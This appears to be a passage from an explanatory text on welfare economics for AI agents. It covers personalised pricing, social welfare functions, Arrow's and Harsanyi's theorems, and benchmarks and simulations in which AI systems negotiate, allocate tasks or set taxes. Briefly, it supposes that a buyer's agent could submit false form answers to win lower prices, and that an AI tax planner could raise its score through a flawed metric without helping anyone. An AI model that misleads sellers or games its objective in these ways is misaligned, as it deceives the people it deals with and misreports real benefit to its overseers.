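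Most customers could gain even though customers as a group lost, because the gains were small and some of the losses were large. The lowest price was $126, so nobody could save more than $201 a month. A company that would have paid $1,500 had far more to lose. If its personalised price was $1,400, most of its surplus went to ZipRecruiter. If ZipRecruiter overestimated what the company would pay and charged $1,600, the company didn't subscribe, and neither side got the surplus. Such lost sales help explain why consumers lost more than ZipRecruiter gained.

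A second experiment, with new customers, confirmed part of this. ZipRecruiter earned $41.59 per potential customer with capped personalised prices and $37.79 when it charged everyone $249. The model had predicted both figures to within 60 cents. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). The consumer surplus figures are less certain, because nobody observes surplus directly. The first experiment tested no price above $399, so the estimates for customers willing to pay thousands of dollars rely on extrapolation.

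The 63% also depends on which price the personalised prices are compared with. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, and every personalised price was higher, so no customer gained relative to that price. Dubé and Misra's working paper estimates that consumer surplus was 47% lower under personalised pricing than at $99. The best single price is a reasonable baseline if ZipRecruiter was going to raise its price anyway, which it did, to $249. Capped personalised pricing lowered consumer surplus by 11% compared with charging everyone $249.

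Restricting the seller's data doesn't always protect buyers. Dubé and Misra calculated prices for 62 combinations of customer information. All of them left consumers with less surplus than a single price did, but some combinations with less information were worse for consumers than using all of it. A seller with cruder information may put a customer in the wrong group and charge too much.

### When the buyer has an agent too

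Dubé and Misra assume that customers can't work out which answers would get them a lower price. In 2015, a business had little reason to fill in the registration form repeatedly to find out. An AI agent could do so with little effort, although false answers would also make the website worse at finding suitable candidates.

A buyer's agent can also refuse a price, and this can cause trades to fail even when both sides want a fair division. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, considers a seller's agent that promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, and a buyer's agent that insists on a share σ. Each applies its rule to its own estimate of what the product is worth to the buyer, mˢ for the seller's agent and mᴮ for the buyer's. They can trade only if

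(1 − η) × mˢ ≤ (1 − σ) × mᴮ.

Suppose both agents think Ben should keep a quarter of the laptop's value. The seller's agent estimates that the laptop is worth $400 to Ben and asks for $300. Ben's agent estimates $360 and will pay no more than $270. They don't trade, even though they follow the same rule and both estimates are far above the seller's cost of $200. Proof that the seller's agent kept its promise wouldn't help, because the agents disagree about what the laptop is worth to Ben.

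Xie also cites evidence that customers react to price differences over time. In an experiment by Anderson and Simester, seeing deeper discounts on an item led customers who had recently paid more for it to place 14.8% fewer orders over 28 months. Dubé and Misra's 19% doesn't include this backlash or competitors' responses.

### Profit, surplus and the number of winners

A designer who wants to predict whether sellers will adopt personalised pricing should use Dubé and Misra's figure of a 19% rise in profit. The designer of a shopping agent should look at how personalised pricing affects that agent's user. A small company may save money, since small companies were among the most likely to receive prices below $327. A large company's agent might do better to withhold information about its client.

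For someone setting the rules of a marketplace, the 63% is the least informative of the three figures, because a company that saves $10 counts as much as one that loses $1,000. The 25% fall in consumer surplus reflects the size of gains and losses, but a dollar counts the same whether it goes to a small business or a large one. Dubé and Misra show that a welfare measure that gives more weight to buyers with little surplus can favour personalised pricing.

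Consumer surplus should also be reported alongside sellers' gains or losses. In Ning's subscription simulation, buyers gained 20.14 units from verified totals while sellers lost 14.51, so about 72% of the buyers' gain was money that sellers would otherwise have had. A marketplace might still want that transfer, but it shouldn't count all 20.14 units as new value.

At ZipRecruiter, the $499 cap reduces the loss of consumer surplus from 25% to 2% and still leaves the company with 8% more revenue than a single price would. Looking at only consumer surplus or only revenue would not identify this option. The estimated sum of consumer surplus and revenue is $1.26 per potential customer higher than with a single price, but that difference is well within the uncertainty of the revenue estimates.

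## Combining several people's welfare into one number

Adding ZipRecruiter's revenue to its customers' surplus counts every dollar equally, whoever receives it. This sum is a social welfare function, a rule that combines several people's welfare into one number for ranking outcomes. Other social welfare functions rank the same outcomes differently.

Suppose an agent can arrange one of three deals between Ben and Ana. The table shows how much welfare each person would gain from each deal, compared with no deal. Assume for now that a point of welfare means the same for both.

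| Deal | Ben's gain | Ana's gain | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Middle | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 4 |
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

All three deals are Pareto efficient, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them. The utilitarian sum, Σ uᵢ, adds up everyone's welfare and ranks the lopsided deal highest. The Rawlsian minimum, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the welfare of whoever is worst off, and it ranks the equal deal highest. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, ranks the middle deal highest. For two people it is

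(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are what each would have without an agreement. Economists call this pair of values the disagreement point.

In the table both fallbacks are zero. Suppose instead that Ben could get 7 points by dealing with somebody else. His gains from the three deals are then 5, 1 and −2. He would refuse the equal deal, and the lopsided deal now has a higher Nash product than the middle one, 5 against 4. Maximising the Nash product therefore gives more to people with better alternatives. That makes sense for an agent mediating a bargain, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness if Ana has no alternative because she is poor.

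A weighted sum, Σ wᵢuᵢ, multiplies each person's welfare by a weight before adding. If Ben's weight is 1 and Ana's is w, the lopsided deal scores 12 + w, the middle deal 8 + 4w and the equal deal 5 + 5w. The lopsided deal scores highest if w is below 4/3, the middle deal if w is between 4/3 and 3, and the equal deal if w is above 3.

The minimum has an odd feature: it treats (5, 5) and (5, 100) as equally good. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe a repair called leximin, which breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off people. They also describe a family of rules that runs from the sum to the minimum:

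W = −Σ exp(−γuᵢ).

The larger γ is, the more the rule favours the worse off. In the example, the lopsided deal ranks first at γ = 0.01, the middle deal at 0.1 and the equal deal at 1. All of these rules rank outcomes by people's welfare alone, so rights and freedom count only through their effect on welfare.

### What a dollar to Ana is worth

At a price of $240, Ben would get $160 of surplus from buying the laptop and Ana would get $120. The seller gets $40 either way. If a dollar to Ana counts w times as much as a dollar to the others, selling to her ranks higher when 120w > 160, which means w > 4/3.

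This threshold depends on the price, even though total surplus does not. At $320, Ben would gain $80 and Ana $40, so w would have to be above 2.

The usual argument for such weights is that an extra dollar does less for people who have more. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, the value of a dollar is proportional to 1/income. Ana's weight is then above 4/3 if her income is less than three-quarters of Ben's, assuming the seller is as well off as Ben. If the value of a dollar is instead proportional to 1/income², an income below about 87% of Ben's is enough. Somebody has to choose between these curves, because people's incomes alone don't determine which one to use.

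When money can change hands, selling the laptop to Ana isn't the best option at any positive weight, however large. As in the Kaldor-Hicks example, Ben could buy it and pay her $130, which leaves both better off than if she had bought it.

### The information behind each rule

Suppose the designer measures Ana's welfare on a scale with units half as large, so that her gains become 2, 8 and 10. Her life has not changed, but the middle deal now has the highest sum, with 16 points against 14 and 15, and also the highest minimum. The top deal stays the same only under the Nash product, because doubling Ana's gains doubles every product.

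The sum requires a common unit, so that a gain to Ana can be compared with a loss to Ben. It doesn't require a common zero, since adding 100 to all of Ana's numbers raises every total by 100. To use the minimum, the designer needs to know only who is worse off, not by how much. If the designer replaces the original gains with their square roots, the equal deal still has the highest minimum, but the middle deal now has the highest sum. A weighted sum needs the same information as the plain sum, plus a reason for the weights.

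The Nash product doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, but it requires knowing how strongly each person prefers one deal to another and what each would have without a deal.

### Arrow's theorem

Often a designer knows only how each person ranks the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining such rankings can meet four conditions at once, if there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. The rule must produce a complete and consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. If everybody ranks x above y, the rule must too. Its ranking of x and y may depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, there must be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.

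Majority voting on each pair fails the consistency condition. Suppose three people rank three products A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the overall ranking is circular.

Scoring options by points avoids the circle but breaks independence. Suppose each person gives 2 points to their favourite and 1 to their second choice. If three people rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two people move C to the bottom of their lists, A beats B by 8 to 7, even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

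Rankings also leave out how much each person gains or loses. Ben ranks the three deals from lopsided to equal, and Ana ranks them in the opposite order. Their rankings would be the same if the gains, with Ben's listed first, were (5.2, 1), (5.1, 4) and (5, 50). Moving from the first deal to the third would then take only 0.2 points from Ben and give Ana 49 more, but a rule that uses only rankings would have to give the same result as before.

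Knowing how strongly each person feels isn't enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Blackorby and Bossert report that Amartya Sen extended the result in 1970 to rules that use the relative sizes of each person's own gains but can't compare one person's gains with another's. Blackorby and Bossert consider comparisons between people the most promising way to avoid the impossibility.

Sen's version does not apply to the Nash product, because the product violates independence. In the example, Ben's fallback affected how the product ranked two other deals, even though it did not change what either person gained by moving between them. A rule can therefore be usable without comparing people's welfare. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) defends a broad version of the claim that social choice needs such comparisons, but accepts that the narrow version is false.

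AI researchers sometimes apply Arrow's theorem too widely. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language models debate how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. They take the theorem to imply that no debate procedure can guarantee a fair outcome. But their formal model gives each patient a numerical utility between 0 and 1 and then adds or compares these numbers, which uses information that Arrow's conditions exclude. The difficulty arises more simply from their design of the problem, in which no single allocation is best by the sum, the minimum, a measure of equality and a weighted sum all at once.

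### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a few modest premises about risk lead to the sum. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them in terms of lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes are uncertain:

1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for everyone together, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
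2. Each person's own ranking, from better to worse for that person, obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

The theorem says that the overall ranking then maximises the expected value of a sum of individual utilities.

A coin toss shows how the premises work together. Suppose it decides between the lopsided deal, (12, 1), and its mirror image, (1, 12), where the numbers are utilities of the kind that expected utility theory uses. Each person's expected utility is 6.5. By the third premise, the toss is exactly as good as a deal that gives both people 6.5 for certain. By the first premise, its overall value W is the average of the values of its two outcomes, so

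W(6.5, 6.5) = ½ W(12, 1) + ½ W(1, 12).

The sum satisfies this equation, with 13 on both sides. The minimum gives 6.5 on the left and 1 on the right, and the product gives 42.25 and 12. If the equation must hold for every lottery, only weighted sums satisfy it.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling Ana's numbers would represent her preferences just as well, so the theorem shows only that the plain sum is correct for some choice of units, without identifying that choice.

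Each premise about the group has critics. Greaves notes that someone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to reject the third. The toss is certain to leave one person with 12 and the other with 1, while the sure deal leaves them equal, so an egalitarian may prefer the sure deal even though neither person does beforehand. Peter Diamond questioned the first premise in 1967. If giving a laptop to Ben is exactly as good overall as giving it to Ana, the premise implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ben, although the toss seems fairer.

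Sen's objection is that the utilities describe which gambles are better for a person, and they may not be proportional to how well that person's life goes. Suppose the gains in the original table measure welfare, but everyone dislikes risk so much that their utility is the square root of their welfare. Adding utilities gives about 4.46 for the lopsided deal, 4.83 for the middle deal and 4.47 for the equal deal. Harsanyi's theorem would then support the middle deal, while a utilitarian who adds welfare would choose the lopsided one.

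Greaves replies that this objection is about the meaning of words. Before decision theory, she argues, "well-being" had no definite scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing fixed whether one improvement was twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi supplied a scale and then proved a result about it, so he had no separate quantity to confuse with utility. Even if she is right about the word, a designer still has to decide whether Ana's dislike of gambling should affect how much her gains count when no gamble is involved.

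### Comparing one person with another

Arrow thought that comparisons of utility between people had no meaning. A designer who agrees can stop at Pareto efficiency, but an agent that has to arrange one of the three deals needs a further criterion. If it consistently chooses the middle deal over the lopsided one by adding gains, it is treating 3 points for Ana as worth at least 4 for Ben. Maximizing total surplus also compares utility between people. The Nash product avoids such comparisons only by letting people's fallbacks influence the result, and someone still has to decide that this is acceptable.

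One way to compare people's welfare is to imagine being each person in turn. Harsanyi's impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone. The observer would expect 6.5, 6 or 5 points from the three deals, and so would choose the lopsided one, which has the highest expected score. Rawls also imagined people who don't know who they will be, but he thought they would make the worst outcome as good as possible, and so choose the equal deal. Someone imagining being Ana still needs to know how good her life would be, with her tastes as well as her income, so the thought experiment doesn't supply the numbers either.

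Another approach is to measure everyone's welfare in a natural unit. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people on both practical and conceptual grounds, and uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If one increment counts the same for everyone, a designer can in principle add them up. Someone who notices finer differences would then count for more, which not everybody will accept.

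Software can more easily rescale each person's numbers so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. In the example, the lopsided and equal deals then total 1 each, and the middle deal totals 1.18. But rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so a person choosing between two similar paperbacks would have as much influence as one choosing between two medical treatments.

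The remaining common method applies welfare weights to money. It is practical because incomes are easier to observe than happiness, but it treats two people with the same income alike even if one is ill and has much greater needs.

### When the rule changes the right answer

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In each scenario, two players choose between two actions, and a language model wrote the payoffs. The tested models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The paper also calculated which outcome was best by the minimum (the lower of the two players' payoffs) and by the Nash product, using each player's lowest payoff in the game as the disagreement point. The sum, the minimum and the Nash product gave the same best outcome in 90% of scenarios,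 and all the exceptions were games of Chicken.

In the game of Chicken, each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if both hold firm. For example, two companies' agents might argue over a contract clause when the whole project will collapse if neither gives way.

| Outcome | First company | Second company | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
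| Both give way | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 169 |
| Only the first holds firm | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 165 |
| Both hold firm | −10 | −10 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

The sum is the same whether both companies compromise or one gets its way, but the minimum and the Nash product are both higher when they compromise. Mutual compromise alone had the highest sum in 61% of Cobben and colleagues' Chicken scenarios. It tied with the one-sided outcome in 33% and had a lower sum than that outcome in the remaining 6%.

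With so many ties, small changes to the payoffs matter. When Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs many times while keeping their order, the outcome with the highest sum changed in 67% of draws for Chicken. It never changed in the other games, although for the Prisoner's Dilemma they kept only draws in which mutual cooperation had the highest sum. The models' scores fell by 8 points on average, but their ranking barely changed.

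The agreement outside Chicken is weaker evidence than it appears that the choice of rule doesn't matter. In four of the other five games, both players do better when their actions match, so the agreement comes mostly from the structure of the game. When a buyer and seller bargain over a price, by contrast, every dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses.

### When the ranking of models barely changes

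Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested the rules on negotiation. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in which AI buyers and sellers negotiate a price and other terms, such as the delivery date or the length of a lease. Liu and colleagues divided each side's surplus by the largest joint surplus available, counted failed deals as zero, and averaged the results.

| Model | Product (at most 0.25) | Sum (at most 1) | Minimum (at most 0.5) |
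|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.075 | 0.54 | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.064 | 0.43 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.060 | 0.41 | 0.119 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.044 | 0.29 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.043 | 0.35 | 0.083 |

Switching between the sum, the product and the minimum changes only the order of the bottom two models, probably because the agents wasted so much surplus. When surplus is wasted, a better contract can raise both sides' gains, and therefore all three scores. If every agent found the best terms, the sum would always be 1, and only the product and the minimum could separate the models.

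The averages hide a difference between the two models' individual contracts. Claude's contracts came close to the maximum joint surplus 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. But 8.5% of Claude's contracts and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both close to the maximum and fairly evenly split, so almost all of Claude's additional near-maximum contracts split the surplus unevenly.

The top of the ranking depended more on how Liu and colleagues measured each side's utility than on which rule they chose. When they rescored the same contracts assuming diminishing returns from improvements in the non-price terms, Claude overtook Gemini on the product, 0.071 to 0.068.

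### Models that hand out work

In these two studies the models acted for, or advised, one side. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, instead put 20 models in charge of a small community. Each model assigned a series of question-answering and mathematics tasks to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. Its score was

(1 − Gini) × return on investment.

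The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the allocator divides the tasks. It is 0 if every recipient gets the same number and approaches 1 if one recipient gets them all. Return on investment is the number of tasks solved relative to the cost of the answers. The AI Economist, a simulated tax planner, similarly multiplies equality by productivity.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return on investment | Score |
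|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| A recipient with one of the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models put output ahead of equality, but the models gave up a lot of equality without gaining much output, which looks more like poor judgement than a utilitarian outlook. All 20 shared tasks less evenly than random choice did, yet the highest return any model achieved was 69.46, little more than half of what the simple output-seeking rule produced. Random choice also scored higher than 15 of the 20 models.

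Shi and colleagues found a probable cause. The models had each recipient's public rating at the start. Several leading chat models kept relying on these ratings instead of on how the recipients were performing, so they may have concentrated the work on the wrong recipients.

The balance between equality and return also depended on the prompt. When the instructions limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. Across ten models, threatening penalties for inequality or promising rewards for equality raised the equality score by 0.08 on average and lowered output somewhat. Appeals to norms or to fairness as a value raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.03. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that the models' preferences are easy to influence. But promising a reward for equality also signals what the operator wants, so some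 of the change may be ordinary instruction-following.

Despite its name, the score isn't strictly a social welfare function. It counts receiving a task as a benefit, and the recipients don't get the output. An allocator that gave everybody the same amount of unpleasant work would get the maximum score for equality.

### Alignment as a choice among welfare impacts

These benchmarks apply a welfare rule to results after the fact. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how a designer could apply one when training a model whose choices affect many people.

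Suppose one agent often has to choose between two laptops on behalf of both Ana and Ben. One is $40 cheaper, and the other lasts a year longer. An extra year is worth $20 to Ana and $70 to Ben. If the agent picks the cheaper laptop with probability q, its average effect, compared with choosing by coin toss, is

ψ = (q − ½) × (40, −1),

where the first number is dollars saved and the second is years of use. Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's impact. Person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, the impact multiplied feature by feature by that person's values, θₙ, and then added up. Ana's values are (1, 20) and Ben's are (1, 70). If the agent always buys the cheaper laptop, the impact is (20, −½), so Ana gains 20 − 10 = 10 and Ben loses 15. If it always buys the longer-lasting one, Ana loses 10 and Ben gains 15.

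With many kinds of choice and many features, a model's parameters affect welfare in complicated ways. But any weighted sum of welfare is still a simple linear function of the impact:

Σ wₙUₙ = (Σ wₙθₙ) · ψ.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides. Each impact in its interior corresponds to exactly one setting of the parameters that affect the model's choices, and a model can get arbitrarily close to any impact on the boundary. A designer can therefore choose the welfare consequences first and then work out which model would produce them.

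This makes it easy to add a minimum guarantee. To maximize the plain sum, the agent should always buy the longer-lasting laptop, for a total gain of 5. If the designer adds a floor that limits Ana's loss to 4, the agent buys the cheaper laptop 30% of the time. Ana then loses 4, Ben gains 6, and the total gain falls to 2. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a floor works like an extra welfare weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Here, Ana's weight rises from 1 to 1.5. Setting the floor as high as possible for everyone gives the Rawlsian minimum.

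The same approach shows which rule developers already use in a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a model on their pooled choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if training and use involve the same mix of questions, the resulting model has the same average impact as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how many people prefer an option and little on how much they care. Suppose three annotators would each gain 20 from the cheaper laptop, and a fourth would gain 90 from the longer-lasting one. If they label consistently, the trained model picks the cheaper laptop 75% of the time, although the longer-lasting one has the higher total gain, by 90 to 60.

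Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the rules using people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. In the language-model data, which came from 2,387 annotators, both the utilitarian sum and ordinary training left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. A small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of this loss.

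These results depend on a fixed list of features capturing what people care about, and on the designer knowing roughly which choices the model will face. They also depend on comparing how much different people care. The researchers estimated each person's values from their choices alone, with a formula that treats inconsistency as random noise. In such a model, the only sign that somebody cares more is more consistent choices, so an annotator who answers in a hurry counts for less than a careful one with the same values. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights and floors, but point out that developers already set the weights implicitly when they decide who labels the data.

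## Optimising a welfare function in a simulated economy

Taxes can change how much Ana and Ben earn, whereas an agent's choice of laptop for them doesn't. If a planner takes more of Ben's pay to give to Ana, Ben may work less, which leaves less to give. The best tax under any social welfare function therefore depends on how people respond, and a planner can try to learn this in a simulation.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) began this line of work at the software company Salesforce with *The AI Economist*. They simulated four workers who gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. A house earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. The workers learn by trial and error to increase their own utility, which rises with coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with labour. Without being assigned jobs, the low-skilled workers learned to gather and sell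 materials, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build houses.

A separate neural network, the planner, sets the income tax. The workers and the planner learn together:

1. At the start of each tax year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. Everyone faces the same rates.
2. The workers gather, trade and build for 100 steps, knowing the rates.
3. The simulation collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers. Each run lasts ten tax years.
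4. Training then adjusts the workers towards actions that raised their own utility, and the planner towards rates that raised a social score.

Training the planner and the workers together is hard because each keeps changing the conditions the other has to learn under. A very high top tax rate may raise a lot of money until workers learn to respond to it, and much less afterwards. Workers who face heavy taxes too early may never learn that building is profitable. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first. They then introduced the planner with a 10% limit on its rates and raised the limit gradually to 100%.

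### What the score rewards

The planner's main score was

equality × productivity,

where productivity is the total number of coins the workers hold. Equality is 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1) for N workers, so it is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

The product looks like an even compromise, but it favours the poor more strongly than it appears to. With four workers, it multiplies out to

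2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0x₄,

where x₁ is the number of coins the poorest worker has and x₄ the number the richest has. If the four have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the score is 66.7. If the richest has 60 instead, it is still 66.7, because the gain in productivity exactly cancels the loss of equality. The planner still has a reason to let the richest worker earn, because that worker pays taxes and buys materials from the others. The score also ignores effort, so it is the same whether the workers earned their coins easily or exhausted themselves.

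### Results against other tax systems

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's tax policy with having no taxes, with US federal rates, and with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Relative to no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, which implies a score about 31% higher. It scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, the next best policy.

Saez's formula gives the tax rate on an extra dollar at income z:

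τ(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e).

G is the weight that the welfare function gives to people who earn more than z, and α measures how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The tax rate is higher when society places less value on extra money for high earners and when those earners respond less to taxes.

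The comparison was somewhat unfair to Saez's formula, which maximises a weighted sum of utilities rather than equality times productivity. In a follow-up also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained and compared planners on both objectives, and set the formula's elasticity to whichever value worked best.

| Planner's lead over the Saez formula | 4 workers | 10 workers |
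|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Utility weighted by 1/income | 8% | 2% |

The planner still did better, but only slightly, with ten workers and the kind of objective that Saez's formula is meant for.

Part of the remaining gap comes from trade, which the formula leaves out. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials, their price fell, and the poorest workers earned less, although none of them was in that bracket. The elasticity estimated from the simulated incomes by a standard method was 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. With 1 − G = 0.6 and α = 2, for example, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would lower the tax rate from 26% to 9%.

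The choice of objective also changed which conventional tax system performed better. The Saez formula always scored higher than US rates on weighted utility, but US rates often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The planner's tax schedules for the two objectives were similar with four workers but clearly different with ten.

### Real players

Zheng and colleagues also tested a schedule from their 2020 simulations on people, who played in groups of four for real money. They removed trading because they couldn't find an interface that people could use quickly enough. They also divided the income brackets by three because people earned less than the AI workers.

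In one batch of games, the AI schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and only its lead over no taxes was statistically significant. In another batch, it clearly beat all three alternatives on utility weighted towards poorer players, a measure the planner hadn't been trained to maximise.

Zheng and colleagues dropped the 14 of 125 games in which total production was below 1,000 coins, to exclude sessions with connection problems. But production is half of the main score, so if a tax schedule had badly discouraged work, this rule could have removed its worst results. People also did things that the AI workers had not learned to do, such as blocking others from the wood and stone or trapping them in corners.

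### Language models as planners

Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Legislative Models* that the AI Economist's planner performed just as well when they replaced its detailed information about the workers' holdings and the market with constants. One fixed set of seven tax rates was evidently enough in that simulation, and finding such a set is much easier than learning how to adjust the rates to events.

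They proposed using a language model instead. Its prompt describes the situation and lists the policies tried so far with their results, and the model suggests the next one. They tested this in three simulated dilemmas, where the planner's score was based on the agents' total rewards. In one, seven agents harvest apples, which stop growing back if the agents strip a patch bare. In another, the apples stop growing unless an agent leaves them to clean a river.

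| Planner | Apple harvest: score | Test steps needed | River clean-up: score | Test steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 | 36,000 | 35.6 | 90,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 | 51,000 | 39.2 | 89,000 |
| AI Economist | 44.7 | 984,000 | 43.9 | 2,465,000 |
| Simple trial and error | 44.0 | 587,000 | 38.2 | 2,003,000 |

The language models needed far fewer tests than the AI Economist but did worse in the river dilemma, where the best policy pays agents a lot to clean and the models tended not to propose extreme values. They also did worse in every dilemma when the prompt didn't describe the situation, so part of their advantage came from prior knowledge of such problems.

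Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used language models for the workers as well. They gave 100 workers skills based on US census data and a short biography each, and let them choose their weekly hours. The planner maximised

Σ uᵢ / zᵢ,

each worker's utility divided by their income before tax. Its schedule scored 93% higher than US federal rates. The paper's abstract also reports an improvement on Saez, but the results show the opposite. A schedule that Karten and colleagues found by searching around the planner's own, and labelled Saez, scored 114% higher than US rates. The Saez formula also won in a simpler test with three tax brackets.

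The 93% is hard to interpret as a gain in welfare. Workers lost utility if the language model judged from their biographies that they were dissatisfied with their taxes. In one biography, an entrepreneur feels that higher taxes are a punishment for success. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a tax schedule one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. The planner could therefore raise the score considerably by choosing taxes that suited the workers' opinions, even if nobody had more money or free time.

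Dividing utility by income also means that the score can rise when a worker becomes worse off. A worker with a utility of 10 and an income of 100 adds 0.1 to the score. If a tax change leads them to earn only 50 and their utility falls to 8, they add 0.16. Total labour held steady in Karten and colleagues' runs, so this probably wasn't the source of the gain, but a planner that searched harder might find tax changes that raise the score this way.

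*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simulator to US data and let a language model try out taxes in it before choosing. With GDP as its goal, the model chose lower and less progressive taxes than it did without the simulator, and simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.9% higher. With social welfare as its goal, it instead chose higher and more progressive taxes than it did without the simulator. Welfare in the final year was 34.4% higher, but GDP was 11.1% lower and people worked 12.4% fewer hours.

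### Letting the players vote

All of these planners maximise an objective that researchers chose. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI system at DeepMind to design a rule that people would vote for.

In their game, four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. The table compares three standard rules when one player has 10 coins, the other three players have 2 each, and these poorer players contribute everything. Each cell shows how many coins the rich player and each poor player have at the end of the round.

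| Fund divided | Rich player contributes everything | Rich player contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.4 and 6.4 | 12.4 and 2.4 |
| By coins contributed | 16 and 3.2 | 10 and 3.2 |
| By share of own coins contributed | 6.4 and 6.4 | 10 and 3.2 |

The poor players do best if the rich player contributes and the fund is divided either equally or according to what share of their own coins each player put in. But under both rules, the rich player does better by contributing nothing.

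Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how these players contributed and voted. The AI system then tried out rules on the simulated players and learned to maximise the votes its rules received. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The researchers used the new data to update the simulated players and repeated the process.

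The final rule won 66.2% of votes against equal division, 60.8% against division by coins contributed, and 54.5% against division by the share of their own coins each player contributed. It resembled the last of these, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Koster and colleagues also trained experienced players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 per vote. The AI's rule won 63.3% of votes against these human referees, who gave poor players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. When inequality was greatest, the AI's rule had no clear advantage over division by share of own coins, winning 47.4% of votes.

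One objection is that a majority can vote to take from a minority. In every unequal group, three poorer players could outvote one richer player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger in general but consider it less acute for the distribution of wealth, since the disadvantaged usually outnumber the advantaged. They suggest building protection for minorities into the AI's objective. Somebody would then again have to decide whom to protect and how much, which the vote was supposed to avoid.

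Another of their experiments shows that the rich player in this game was protected by being able to withhold contributions. They trained a second rule on simulated players who simply maximised their own earnings. With unequal endowments, this rule paid out mainly to the poorer players. When real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everybody with less. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the original rule. The rich player had only one vote in four but could withhold more coins than anyone else. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection.

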